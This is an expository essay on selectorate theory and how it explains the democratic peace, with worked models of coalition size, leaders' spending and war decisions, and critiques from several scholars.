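# Selectorate theory and the democratic peace

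## Leaders, their backers and the democratic peace

Selectorate theory explains what political leaders do by how many people's support they need to stay in office. A leader who depends on a dozen generals can keep each of them happy with money and posts, but the same budget split among millions of voters comes to almost nothing per head, so a leader who depends on millions has to offer policies that benefit the whole country. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory in the 1990s. One of their first uses for it was to explain the democratic peace, the finding that democracies very rarely, and perhaps never, go to war with each other. Roughly, they argue that a lost war is a policy failure, and a leader with millions of backers can't compensate them for it. Democratic leaders therefore pick wars they expect to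 win and fight them hard, and two such leaders facing each other have good reason to settle.

In selectorate theory, democratic and autocratic leaders have the same motive, which is to stay in office, if only because they can't pursue their other goals without it. Any difference in their behaviour must therefore come from the institutions around them.

### The selectorate and the winning coalition

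The theory describes those institutions by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader and a chance of joining the group that keeps the leader in power. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In a dictatorship it may be the people with the right military rank or party membership. In a later summary of the theory, Siverson and Bueno de Mesquita allow that the selectorate can even be abroad, as when a foreign government imposes a ruler. Residents outside the selectorate are the disenfranchised, who live under the leader's policies but cannot join the winning coalition.

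Leaders reward support with two kinds of benefit. Public goods, such as national defence, clean air or the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country, and nobody can be excluded from them. Private goods, such as money, jobs, monopolies or tolerance of bribery, go only to members of the winning coalition. Leaders keep whatever they don't spend on either.

Most real policies mix public and private goods. A defence contract protects the whole country and also enriches the contractor, and it is more of a private good if the government hands the work to a crony than if it takes open bids. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, take a clearer example from Robert Bates's work on African agriculture. Many governments there made themselves the only legal buyer of crops and paid farmers less than the world price. They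 then kept production up with cheap loans, seed, fertiliser and irrigation. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but the government could give the subsidies only to its friends.

### Three kinds of regime

Suppose fifteen officers run a country of ten million adults, and the head of the junta needs the support of eight of them. W is eight and S is fifteen, so both are small. They are also small in a traditional monarchy, where a royal family and some nobles take the place of the officers.

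Now suppose the head of the junta founds a party, gives every adult a vote and has loyal officials count the ballots. S jumps to ten million, because anyone might in principle rise into the inner circle. W stays small, because the support of a few hundred security chiefs, party bosses and businessmen may be enough. In the theory, this autocracy with rigged elections (small W, large S) differs greatly from the junta, even though a small group holds power in both. Each of the eight officers would be hard to replace, while each of the few hundred has millions of possible substitutes and so has much more to lose by deserting the leader. The resulting attachment to the leader is called the loyalty norm.

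If the country then holds honest elections, W jumps into the millions as well, and the result is a democracy, with both numbers large.

S is ambiguous in the middle case. In a one-party state, it could mean the party's members or everyone who casts a meaningless ballot, and those numbers can differ by a factor of ten or more. The difference matters little for the broad classification, since W is tiny next to either figure, but it matters more for measuring S.

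Even in a democracy, W can be well below half the electorate. Take a parliament of 100 single-member districts with 1,000 voters each, two parties, and a prime minister who needs a majority of seats. The prime minister's party can win the 51 districts it needs with 501 votes in each, which is 25,551 votes out of 100,000, or about a quarter. With three evenly matched parties, 334 votes can win a district, and the share needed falls to about 17%. A president whom voters elect directly in a two-candidate race needs about half. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides on regime type and war, uses this difference to argue for W and S over the usual labels, because political scientists routinely rate presidential and single-member-district parliamentary systems as equally democratic even though the winning coalition is larger in presidential ones.

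By the same reasoning, a government with elections can have a small coalition. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, which sets out the theory in full, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) discuss the interim government that the United States backed in Afghanistan after the fall of the Taliban. Hamid Karzai needed the support of a few tribal leaders drawn from a small pool. The book predicts bloc voting where local leaders can deliver their followers' support wholesale, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expected elections, if they came, to change little.

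### A finding about pairs of states

Writers usually trace the idea that a country's form of government affects its wars to Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay "Perpetual Peace", although Kant favored republics with representative government and a separation of powers, and did not admire democracy. The modern finding is that two democracies almost never fight a war against each other. This is called a dyadic claim because it concerns pairs of states. The evidence is much weaker for the monadic claim, that democracies fight fewer wars overall. The MIT slides take the common view that democracies are about as prone to conflict as other states. *Does Democracy Cause Peace?* (Ray 1998), a review of the field, lists several studies from the 1990s that cast some doubt on that view and suggest democracies may be somewhat more peaceful in general. Nobody in the debate thinks the monadic effect, if it exists,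 is nearly as strong as the dyadic one.

The dyadic claim began with Dean Babst, who reported in 1972 that no two independent nations with elective governments had fought a war with each other between 1789 and 1941. His article appeared in *Industrial Research*, where almost no specialist in international politics saw it. Melvin Small and David Singer brought the claim to wider attention in 1976 by trying to refute it. Their data showed no wars between democracies apart from "marginal exceptions", but they discounted the pattern.

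The absence of wars between democracies could have been luck, because about 99% of all pairs of states are at peace in an average year and democracies were scarce until recently. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali tested this in 1989 with 271,904 observations, covering virtually every pair of states for each year from 1816 to 1976. They found no wars between democracies, which was significantly fewer than chance would produce, even given how rare wars and democracies both were. Jack Levy had by then called the pattern "as close as anything we have to an empirical law in international relations".

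How close the democratic peace comes to being a law depends on definitions. Most of this research uses the Correlates of War project's threshold, under which an interstate war is a conflict between independent states with at least 1,000 battle deaths. That rules out the American Civil War as a possible exception, since the South was not an independent state. Whether the War of 1812, the Boer War and the Spanish-American War are exceptions depends on what counts as a democracy. Ray proposes a minimum: at least two independent parties compete, at least half of adults may vote, and the country has had at least one peaceful transfer of power between parties through an election. Under that definition, one can argue that there are no exceptions. But a state that denies women the vote is unlikely to meet it, so it also excludes most nineteenth-century states, and the law becomes safer partly because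 it covers fewer cases. Ray concedes that democracy comes in degrees and that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A theory based on the size of W has less need for a cut-off.

### The eight regularities

By the late 1990s researchers had gathered a cluster of further findings around the central one. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, set out to explain eight of them with a single model:

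1. Democracies do not fight wars with one another.
2. They do fight non-democracies, and not just occasionally.
3. They win a disproportionate share of the wars they fight.
4. When two democracies have a dispute, they tend to settle it peacefully.
5. Democracies are more likely to start wars against autocracies than autocracies are to start wars against democracies.
6. In the wars they start, democracies lose fewer lives and fight for less time than non-democracies do.
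7. States in transition to democracy do appear to fight one another.
8. Larger democracies seem more constrained to avoid war than smaller ones.

The eight findings are not equally well supported. The seventh draws on work by Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, who argued in 1995 that democratization makes states more warlike, but Ray thought critics had already answered them persuasively. The findings are also not independent of each other. If democracies choose weak opponents, they will win more often, lose fewer soldiers and finish sooner, so one mechanism could produce both the third and sixth findings. All eight were published before the model, so accounting for them is a weaker achievement than predicting something new.

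Still, the list is useful because many theories can explain why two democracies stay at peace, but far fewer can also explain why the same democracies attack autocracies and usually beat them.

### Shared norms and institutional constraints

Two explanations dominated the field before 1999. According to the first, democracies share norms. Their citizens are used to settling conflicts at home by bargaining and voting, and their leaders take the same approach abroad when they expect the other side to reciprocate. They expect this of other democracies but not of dictators, so they are prepared to fight dictators. This explains the first, second and fourth regularities fairly well.

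The course notes *Selectorate theory* summarise two objections that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors raised to the norms account. The first is that democracies have run covert operations against fellow democracies, which is hard to reconcile with a norm of respect among them. American action against Salvador Allende's elected government in Chile is a familiar example. The second is colonial conquest. Under the norms account, democracies can set aside their scruples when a less scrupulous opponent threatens them, but many of the peoples that Britain and France conquered posed no threat to either country. A defender can amend the theory for each case, for instance by saying that the colonisers didn't regard the conquered as self-governing peoples, but Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors object that such amendments are ad hoc.

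I think covert action, in particular, cuts both ways.

A government that hides an operation from its own voters presumably expects them to object, which is some evidence that the norm exists. Later survey experiments by Jessica Weeks and Michael Tomz (2013), which MIT OpenCourseWare quotes, also support this. American and British respondents were substantially less willing to support military strikes against a democracy than against an otherwise identical autocracy, mainly because they saw the democracy as less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. Their expectations about cost or failure explained little of the difference. These findings make it hard to discard norms altogether. They don't explain why a leader would act on what the public feels, but the leader's need for public support is presumably part of the reason.

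The second explanation is that institutions constrain democratic leaders. These leaders answer to legislatures, courts and voters who will bear the burden of a war, so they are slow to start one, and when two of them quarrel there is time to negotiate. The authors objected that earlier writers "generally just assert that democratic leaders are more constrained". Autocrats are constrained too, since their generals can remove them, and anyone who argues that democrats are more constrained has to explain why.

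The constraints account is also monadic. If fear of the voters keeps a prime minister from going to war, it should do so whoever the opponent is, but that contradicts the second regularity. The 1999 article keeps the idea that institutions restrain leaders but tries to derive the restraint from W and the wish to stay in office. On that account, leaders mainly avoid wars they might lose, so a democratic leader is free to attack a weak autocracy but wary of attacking another democracy that will fight just as hard.

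### From leaders' survival to a general theory

The research programme began with the question of how war affects the leaders who start it. In 1995 Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson published a study of leaders whose countries went to war between 1816 and 1975. They found that going to war put leaders at risk of losing office, and that defeat and heavy casualties raised that risk for every type of leader. Long experience in office protected autocrats much more than it protected democrats. Democratic leaders also chose wars with a lower risk of defeat. The study contains most of the later argument about war, but it compares regime types and does not yet use W and S to explain which features of a regime matter.

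Morrow and Smith joined the project, and the four worked through the model in several drafts before the 1999 article appeared in the *American Political Science Review*. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of the theory, traces earlier uses of the word "selectorate" in research on authoritarian regimes. The four added a formal model in which the sizes of the two groups determine policy. In their 2002 paper, they set war aside and used the model to study how leaders divide a budget, and which institutions the leader, the coalition and everyone else would choose if they could.

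*The Logic of Political Survival* followed in 2003, after a decade of work, according to Samuel Hoff's review. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues open the book by asking why leaders who deliver peace and prosperity so often lose office while those who preside over corruption, war and misery keep it. This question has little to do with the democratic peace.

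## How coalition size decides what leaders provide

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use an example in their 2002 paper to explain why leaders with large coalitions provide more public goods. Suppose a leader has $1,000 and could spend all of it on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten backers, she can pay them $100 each instead, which they would prefer. If she needs a hundred, she can pay them only $10 each, so they would rather have the public good.

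The example shows only how a leader should divide her money. How much of it she must spend depends on what a rival can offer her backers.

### Why backers stay loyal

In the 2002 model, a leader and a challenger compete in every round. The leader has a budget R. She names her coalition, offers a bundle of public and private goods, and keeps whatever is left. The challenger names his own coalition, which must include at least one of her backers, and makes a rival offer. The members of the selectorate then choose between the two. The challenger wins only if fewer than W of the leader's backers stay with her and at least W people choose him. Backers stay if they value the leader's offer at least as much as the challenger's.

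The challenger can promise to spend the entire budget, which is more than the leader wants to spend. But he can't commit to anything beyond the first round. Some people in the selectorate will like him more than others do, because of friendship, ideology or a shared background, and they are the cheapest supporters to keep. Nobody knows who they are until he is in office. He will then rebuild his coalition around them, and someone who helped him to power has only a W/S chance of a place in it. The leader has already chosen her coalition this way, so its members can count on staying.

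Write v for what the leader's bundle is worth to a backer, and u for what it is worth to someone outside the coalition, who gets only the public goods. Let V be what the challenger's all-out offer is worth in the first round, and δ the weight people put on the next round's benefits relative to this round's. If differences in personal liking are very small, the leader spends just enough to satisfy

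V − v = [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × (v − u)

The left side is a backer's first-round gain from defecting. The right side is her expected loss, which is the chance that the new leader drops her times the private goods she would then go without, summed over all later rounds.

This expected loss produces the loyalty norm, though "norm" is slightly misleading because nobody has to feel any obligation to the leader. A larger S strengthens loyalty by making a new leader more likely to drop the defector. A smaller W has the same effect, and it also increases what the defector would lose, because a small coalition gets most of its rewards as private goods.

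*Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides, simplifies this to a single round in which a defector gets the challenger's private goods only with probability W/S. If leaders provide only private goods, the challenger can offer R/W to each member of his coalition, which is worth R/W × W/S = R/S to a potential defector. The leader matches that by giving each of her W backers R/S, for a total of (W/S) × R. With ten backers in a selectorate of 100, she spends a tenth of the budget and keeps the rest.

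The formula gives implausible answers at the extremes. Suppose the autocracy with rigged elections from the previous section, with 300 insiders and a selectorate of ten million, has a budget of $1 billion. The formula implies that the leader could stay in power by paying each insider $100. A chief of secret police could refuse such a sum, because a new ruler would also need someone to run the secret police and would be far more likely to choose him than a random adult. The W/S formula gives everyone in the selectorate the same chance of a place, so it overstates the insiders' fear of exclusion whenever most of the selectorate has only a nominal chance.

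### How much the leader keeps

The repeated model gives more moderate numbers. Suppose benefits have diminishing returns, so that g units of public goods are worth √g to each resident and z units of private goods are worth √z to each person who gets them. A unit of public goods costs p = 10, a unit of private goods costs 1 per recipient, the budget is R = 100, and δ is 0.5. The condition above then has an exact solution. The leader spends this share of the budget:

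[(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δ × (1 − W/S) × p/(W + p))]²

Applied to small versions of the three regimes, it gives:

| Regime | W | S | Leader spends | Leader keeps | Value to a backer | Value to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 10 | 20 | 64 | 36 | 3.58 | 1.79 |
| Rigged elections | 10 | 100 | 48 | 52 | 3.08 | 1.54 |
| Democracy | 50 | 100 | 85 | 15 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The leader does best with rigged elections, and outsiders do best in the democracy. The leader's backers do best in the junta, but they prefer the democracy to the rigged elections, even though the democracy makes them share with forty more people. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive the same ranking in general form. Adding members to a very small coalition dilutes everyone's private goods, but past a certain size, each addition helps the existing members because it weakens the loyalty norm and forces the leader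 to spend more. On this account, a king and his courtiers at first agree on keeping the court small, but if it grows large enough, the courtiers begin to want a more inclusive system and the king doesn't.

When people are more patient, the leader keeps more at everyone else's expense. If δ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the leader with rigged elections keeps 96 of her 100, and even the democratic leader keeps 67. The challenger's advantage is his generous spending in the first round, and patient people give any single round little weight.

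These results hold as long as W is no more than about half of S. If a challenger needs 90 supporters out of 100, the leader can survive by keeping just 11, and the effects of W and S on spending reverse. This may be why such supermajority systems are rare.

Incumbents never lose office in this model, so predicting how long they last takes an extra assumption. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors suggest that the money a leader keeps is a reserve with which she can pay her backers in a crisis. This gives an answer to the question that opens the 2003 book, which is why leaders who govern badly can last. A small coalition and a large selectorate let them save the money that good government would have cost.

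### How loyalty grows with time in office

In the 2002 model, new leaders learn immediately whom they want to keep, an acknowledged simplification of a process that takes years. *Political Life Cycles* (2025), by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, makes the learning gradual. A new leader takes support from whoever will give it, then slowly finds out whom she likes and trusts, and replaces the others. This takes time because supporters try to seem loyal and the leader tells them all that she trusts them until she drops them. Kim Jong Un ousted his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who had helped bring him to power, about a year after consolidating his position. Of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet in 1959, two were out by the end of the year and four more lost their posts in 1960.

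People who survive these early purges have less and less to fear. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, put this into a version of the model that is simple enough to work by hand. Let ρ be the chance that a backer keeps her place until the leader hands out the private goods. She then values the bundle at √g + ρ√z. In this version, the leader spends the whole budget, so pg + Wz = R, and she looks for the mix that her backers value most. At that mix, an extra dollar does as much good spent on public goods as on private goods. The share that goes to public goods is then

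W / (W + pρ²)

and the bundle is worth √(R(W + pρ²)/(pW)) to a backer.

In this example, R = 100, p = 10 and S = 100 stay fixed, and the leader is long established, with backers who are certain of their places (ρ = 1). With W = 10, she spends 50% of the budget on public goods, and each backer gets 5 units of private goods. With W = 90, she spends 90% on public goods, and each backer gets only 0.11 units of private goods. A coalition of 90 out of 100 is larger than almost any real election requires, but with W = 50 the public share is already 83%.

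The incumbency advantage is the difference between what a backer expects from the current leader and what she would expect from a newcomer. Suppose a newcomer's backers keep their places with probability W/S, the winning coalition's share of the selectorate. With W = 10, a backer expects a bundle worth 4.47 from the current leader and 3.18 from a newcomer, an advantage of about 1.29. With W = 90, she expects 3.33 and 3.30, an advantage of about 0.03. A leader with a small coalition can therefore survive a much bigger scandal or policy failure before her backers prefer a newcomer.

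The probability W/S applies only if the newcomer immediately identifies every supporter she dislikes. If she spots each one with probability q, her backers keep their places in the first period with probability 1 − q(1 − W/S). When q is 0.3, this probability is 73% for the small coalition and 97% for the large one, and the advantages shrink to about 0.56 and 0.01. Over ten periods, the small coalition's probability rises to 94% and the public share of its leader's spending falls from 65% to 53%, while the public share in the large coalition stays at about 90%. Private goods and loyalty therefore both grow with tenure, but mostly where the coalition is small.

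Part of this contrast comes from an assumption. Valenzuela Correa and Smith set the share of people a leader likes equal to W/S, because a leader who needs only a few supporters can be choosy. If autocrats and democrats were equally choosy, a new autocrat's backers would have less reason to worry. The gap between W = 10 and W = 90 would be smaller, although private goods would still matter more to the small coalition.

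In the model by Melnick and colleagues, leaders can also keep money for themselves, and they spend less as their backers grow more loyal. Total rewards and public goods fall with tenure and the private share of rewards rises, but the absolute amount of private goods could rise or fall. Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, using expert ratings of corruption to measure private goods. The results matched all three predictions in direction, but the effects of tenure were small. Going from a leader's first year to her tenth lowered total rewards by about 13% of a standard deviation, while doubling coalition size from 0.4 to 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale raised them by about one standard deviation. When they compared each leader only with that leader's other years in office, the decline in freedom of assembly and the increase in torture stayed statistically significant,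 but the other policy results did not. This is a hard test because the average leader lasts only about four years.

### Do public goods buy support?

The argument so far assumes that a public good gives people a reason to support the leader who provides it. But a backer who deserts will still enjoy the leader's clean air and national defence if the leader survives without her. In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue that the theory's core assumptions don't imply that leaders of more inclusive regimes rely on public goods, and that the prediction comes from a few peculiar modelling choices.

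If the leader with $1,000 and a hundred backers can withhold the $10 payment from anyone who deserts, the payment gives each backer a reason to stay whatever the others do. The $20 public good is a reason to stay only if one person's desertion would bring the leader down and end the public good. The $10 buys more loyalty if the chance of that is below one half, and in an electorate of millions the chance is close to zero.

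Arena and Nicoletti suggest that inclusive regimes may be more likely to provide club goods, which many people can share but a leader can withhold from others. Examples would be a subsidy for one industry or a new road in a loyal district. Sharing makes such goods cheaper than individual payments, and the threat of exclusion gives people a reason to stay in the coalition.

A defender of the theory could reply that every member of a minimal coalition is essential. In the 2002 model, the leader recruits exactly W backers and the challenger needs to win over only one of them, so that person's choice decides who rules. This fairly describes a junta whose leader needs eight officers and has eight, but not a mass electorate, where winners usually have votes to spare and no voter knows that hers will be decisive. A slight change to the model might also leave no single backer essential. Bueno de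 Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that if a challenger only had to break up the leader's coalition, without assembling W supporters himself, the leader would recruit extra backers as insurance.

A better defence of the theory is its assumption that people choose as if their choice matters. In the 2002 model, a leader who survives rewards everyone she named at the start, including anyone who chose the challenger. Backers therefore risk nothing by choosing the bundle they prefer. The secret ballot has much the same effect, because the government can't tell whom to punish. Voters may as well vote for the policies they like, and public goods keep their advantage. This seems a reasonable picture of voting in established democracies. It works less well where party agents can monitor votes. It also works less well where a leader needs people to campaign, donate or turn out in bad weather, because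 people can leave those burdens to others.

The secret ballot also limits how well club goods solve the problem. A government can see that a district voted for the opposition, but not which residents did, so each resident can still leave the effort to the neighbours. However, one vote counts for more among 1,000 people than among millions.

A speaker in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* points out that coalitions may also consist of organised groups. A union or church that can deliver 100,000 votes may well be essential even though no individual member is. Its leaders can then bargain for benefits that go to their own members, which again favours club goods.

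The objection does little to weaken the account of small coalitions. In democracies, a larger coalition still plausibly spreads benefits more widely, but it's less certain that the benefits go to everyone. The objection is also relevant to war, since victory is a public good too.

### Who is in the coalition

Arena and Nicoletti still regard coalition size as important, but Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson think the theory puts far too much weight on it. The model assumes everyone in the selectorate wants the same things, so backers are interchangeable and only their number affects policy. In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (2013), Gallagher and Hanson object that this "assumes away politics itself". If industrialists want ports and trained workers while generals want weapons and villas, a coalition of industrialists will get very different policies from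 a coalition of generals of the same size.

Their main evidence comes from East Asia. They argue that, by the theory's logic, every communist state should look like North Korea, with a narrow elite, heavy repression and little concern for the general welfare. Yet China and Vietnam grew quickly and greatly reduced poverty under one-party rule. In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (2012), Hanson and Gallagher add a comparison of divided countries. Both Korean governments began with small ruling groups and ambitious plans to industrialise, and the North's economy kept pace with the South's for decades before starting a long decline in the late 1970s. The South's rulers had built an alliance with big business. The North's coalition consisted of the ruling family, party elites and military officers, and its attempts at reform continued to protect military and industrial interests.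 They also attribute China's turn toward markets after 1978 to a change in who belonged to the coalition and what its members wanted.

They also argue that policy depends on what the state can do. Rulers can keep excluded citizens quiet by improving their lives or by repressing them, and a government with capable institutions can do both at once. This combination is hard to explain with selectorate theory, which counts schools and roads as public goods together with free speech and free assembly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith kept the two kinds together when they added the threat of revolution to the theory in 2009. In that version, public goods make people less eager to revolt but better able to organise. A small-coalition leader under threat therefore cuts public goods of every kind, while a large-coalition leader increases them, and neither builds schools while jailing journalists. Melnick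 and colleagues measure freedom of assembly separately from public services, but their model also has only one kind of public good.

Hanson and Gallagher add that counting political rights as a public good makes part of the theory circular, because the theory then predicts that governments will grant political rights where many people already take part in choosing the leader.

A few well-run autocracies don't refute a claim about averages. But Gallagher and Hanson cite research finding that authoritarian states have both the best and the worst growth records. If nearly all of these states have small winning coalitions, coalition size can't explain much of that difference.

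The East Asian cases are less decisive than they look, though. Hanson and Gallagher assert that W and S stayed the same at each turning point, but they also say that the available measures of both require a leap of faith. If nobody can measure W in China, nobody can be sure that it didn't change in 1978. This uncertainty probably hurts the theory more than its critics, because the theory's predictions depend on W. Their later review, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, questions whether W and S are useful concepts in autocracies with no effective rules for replacing a leader. In such a country, the number of people whose support the ruler needs may become clear only when some of them try to remove him.

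## Why the theory predicts harder effort and more selective wars

Selectorate theory treats victory in war as a public good, because everyone in the country benefits from it or at least escapes the consequences of defeat. A leader deciding how hard to fight therefore has to choose between paying for something everyone enjoys and paying her backers, much as she does when dividing a peacetime budget.

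In 1999 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built this choice into a game between two states in a dispute. One leader moves first and chooses between war and a settlement on fixed terms. If she chooses war, both leaders decide how much of their resources to put into it. Each side's chance of winning depends on both sides' strength and effort. Each country's coalition then decides whether to keep its leader, based on how the war went and how much she has left for private goods.

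### The effort rule

Suppose a leader has a reserve R that she can either spend on the war or share among her W backers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that she wins if she spends it and loses if she doesn't. Victory is worth v to each person in the country. A backer gets v if the leader spends the reserve and R/W if she shares it out, so she spends it if

v > R/W

Suppose the reserve, R, is 100 and victory is worth v = 5 to each person. A leader with ten backers can give each of them 10, twice what victory is worth to them, so she keeps the reserve for them and loses the war. A leader with 90 backers can give each only about 1.1, so she spends the reserve on winning. The two choices are worth the same to backers when there are 20 of them. The small-coalition leader's choice can be very wasteful. In a country of 1,000 people, she gives up a victory worth 5,000 in total to keep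 100 for her backers.

Effort rarely decides a war so completely. If spending the reserve raises the chance of victory by only 25 percentage points, that spending is worth 1.25 to each backer, and a leader prefers it only if she has more than 80 backers. Large-coalition leaders should therefore try harder mainly when the outcome is in doubt, because they have no reason to spend heavily on a war they would win easily.

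The rule also depends on who gets the benefits of victory. Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, points out that the theory's results rely heavily on the assumption that coalition members can't take a disproportionate share. If victory instead brings loot worth L in total, and the leader can give all of it to her backers, each backer compares L/W with R/W, and the size of the coalition cancels out. An autocrat who would control an oilfield's revenue should therefore fight as hard for it as a democrat. The effort rule is more convincing for wars about security or policy than for wars about wealth.

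### Why defeat threatens some leaders more

A leader with a small coalition can survive failures, including a lost war, more easily than one with a large coalition. In the previous section's example, an established leader's incumbency advantage was about 1.29 with ten backers and 0.03 with 90. If a lost war makes each leader worth 1 less to her backers, only the leader with ten backers survives.

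Removing a leader won't undo a lost war, so it isn't obvious why the defeat should make her worth less. Fearon notes that in the selectorate model people lose the value of the war's outcome if they replace the leader, even though the war is already over. This assumption is hard to defend, since a country that has won a war normally keeps what it won under the next government.

A more natural reason is that people learn about the leader's ability from the result. *Political Institutions and War Initiation* (Garfinkel 2010) describes a model by Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides in which voters learn from the outcome of a war how well their leader can handle the economy. Selectorate theory could adopt this idea without changing much else. Backers would then remove a defeated leader because they expect less from her in future, and a small-coalition leader could still use private goods to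 keep her backers' support.

If defeat is more dangerous for a democratic leader, she should need better odds before she fights. But the size of the danger isn't enough on its own, as a small example shows. Suppose these are two leaders' chances of staying in office:

| | After a settlement | After victory | After defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| Autocrat | 90% | 92% | 82% |

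If both leaders cared only about office, each would need an 80% chance of victory to fight, because she would lose four times as much from defeat as she would gain from victory. Their thresholds differ once they have other motives, such as glory, revenge or ideology. Suppose that fighting, win or lose, is worth 5% as much to each leader as holding office. The democrat would then need a 70% chance of victory, but the autocrat would need only 30%. The other motives affect the democrat's decision less because her hold on office depends more on the outcome of the war.

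### Three kinds of pair

The democratic peace comes from effort and selectivity together. To see how, keep the thresholds of 70% and 30%, and suppose that only democracies make an extra effort, which doubles their military strength. Let a state's chance of victory equal its share of the two sides' combined strength. Each leader will then attack targets up to the following strength, measured before any extra effort and as a percentage of her own country's:

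| Attacker | Autocratic target | Democratic target |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 86% | 43% |
| Autocracy | 233% | 117% |

Two democracies of similar strength don't fight, because both would try hard and neither would have much more than an even chance of winning. An even chance is more than enough for two similar autocracies to fight. A democracy will also attack an autocracy that is somewhat weaker than itself, because its leader avoids opponents that will fight back hard but has no reason to spare a weak one. The theory can therefore account for colonial conquest, which is hard to reconcile with the norms explanation.

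According to Garfinkel's summary of the 2003 book, autocrats are about as willing to fight democracies as they are to fight each other, because their survival in office depends less on the war's result. In the table, they still prefer autocratic targets because the result matters a little even to them.

The table also shows a democracy attacking another democracy that has less than 43% of its strength, and many pairs of states are at least that unequal. Selectorate theorists reply that the weaker democracy will usually back down. Its leader has particular reason to fear defeat, because a victor may want to remove her. A beaten democrat who carries out the victor's demands offends the many people she depends on, whereas a beaten autocrat can comply and still reward her few backers. On this account, peace between unequal democracies owes more to intimidation than to mutual respect. It also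 requires the weaker state to be able to make concessions, which a game with fixed terms does not allow.

The fifth regularity, that democracies start wars against autocracies more often than the reverse, is harder to derive from the theory. In the table, an autocracy will attack a democracy slightly stronger than itself, while a democracy attacks only weaker autocracies. If extra effort trebled a state's strength instead of doubling it, a democracy would attack autocracies with up to 129% of its own strength, and an autocracy would attack democracies only up to 78% of its own. The theory can therefore explain this regularity only if effort makes enough difference on the battlefield to outweigh democracies' caution.

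### Time in office and gambling for survival

The 1999 game treats new and established autocrats alike. Valenzuela Correa and Smith distinguish them using their model of growing loyalty. In each period, a leader may get an opportunity for a dispute and decides whether to take it. She then divides her budget among public goods, private goods and diplomatic or military effort. Her backers see how any dispute turned out, along with whatever else has gone well or badly, and decide whether to keep her.

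If there is a dispute, the share of the budget that goes to effort is

1 / (1 + 1/p + ρ²/W)

where p is again the price of public goods and ρ is a backer's chance of keeping her place. As ρ rises with tenure, the leader moves money from effort into private goods. With the previous section's numbers (p = 10, S = 100 and a 30% chance of spotting each disliked supporter), a new leader with ten backers spends 87% of her budget on effort, and a long-established one spends 83%. A leader with 90 backers spends about 90% throughout. These shares are unrealistically high because effort is cheap in the example. The gap between the two regimes is also far smaller than under the rule v > R/W, which has one leader spending everything and the other nothing. That contrast comes partly from making effort an all-or-nothing choice.

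Tenure has a larger effect on whether leaders start disputes. A dispute makes a leader's fortunes more variable, which is bad for someone who would probably have survived without it. Suppose ordinary luck has a standard deviation of 1, and a dispute raises that to 2 without changing the average. For a leader whose lead over a possible replacement is 1, a dispute lowers the chance of survival from 84% to 69%. For an established autocrat with a lead of 4, it lowers the chance from almost 100% to 98%, so she can start a dispute for her own reasons with little risk of losing office.

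Valenzuela Correa and Smith contrast Anthony Eden, who resigned as British prime minister after the Suez Crisis of 1956, with Saddam Hussein, who had ruled Iraq for about ten years when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. A US-led coalition drove Saddam's army out, but his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed.

The theory predicts that autocrats start more disputes the longer they rule, while democrats start them at a roughly constant rate. It also predicts that established autocrats become more tempting targets, because they put less effort into winning. But an autocrat may become more cautious at first as she grows more secure, and turn bolder only when her lead is large. In the example, a dispute lowers a leader's chance of staying in office by about 9 percentage points when her lead is 0.5, and by 15 points when it is 1.

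For a leader who is already likely to lose office, the extra risk is an advantage. With a lead of −1, a dispute raises her chance of survival from 16% to 31%. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. An approaching election can tempt leaders who expect to lose into a dispute and deter those who expect to win. The gamble also weakens the case for peace between democracies, because a prime minister who is about to lose office has less to fear from a defeat, even against an opponent who will fight hard.

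### What changes if the target can refuse

In the 1999 game, the first leader can impose a settlement on terms that neither side can change. Arena and Nicoletti object that the game's prediction of a democratic peace depends largely on this assumption. In most real disputes, one state makes a demand and the other can accept it or refuse.

If the target can refuse a demand and both sides know each other's costs, they always reach a peaceful deal. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost the challenger 5 and the target 15. The target can expect 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting, so it will accept a demand for 65. The challenger can expect only 45 from fighting, so it prefers to make that demand. The leaders' coalitions may affect how costly war is for each leader, and therefore who gets the better deal, but not whether there is a war.

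War becomes possible when the challenger doesn't know the target's costs. Call the challenger's cost c1, and suppose the target's cost c2 is either low or high. A demand for 50 plus the low cost is safe, because either type of target will accept it. A demand for 50 plus the high cost brings in more, but a low-cost target will refuse it and fight. The challenger takes the risk if the probability that the target's cost is high exceeds

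(c1 + low c2) / (c1 + high c2)

With c1 = 5 and possible target costs of 5 and 15, the threshold is 10/20, or 50%. The challenger chooses the safe option more often when the threshold is higher.

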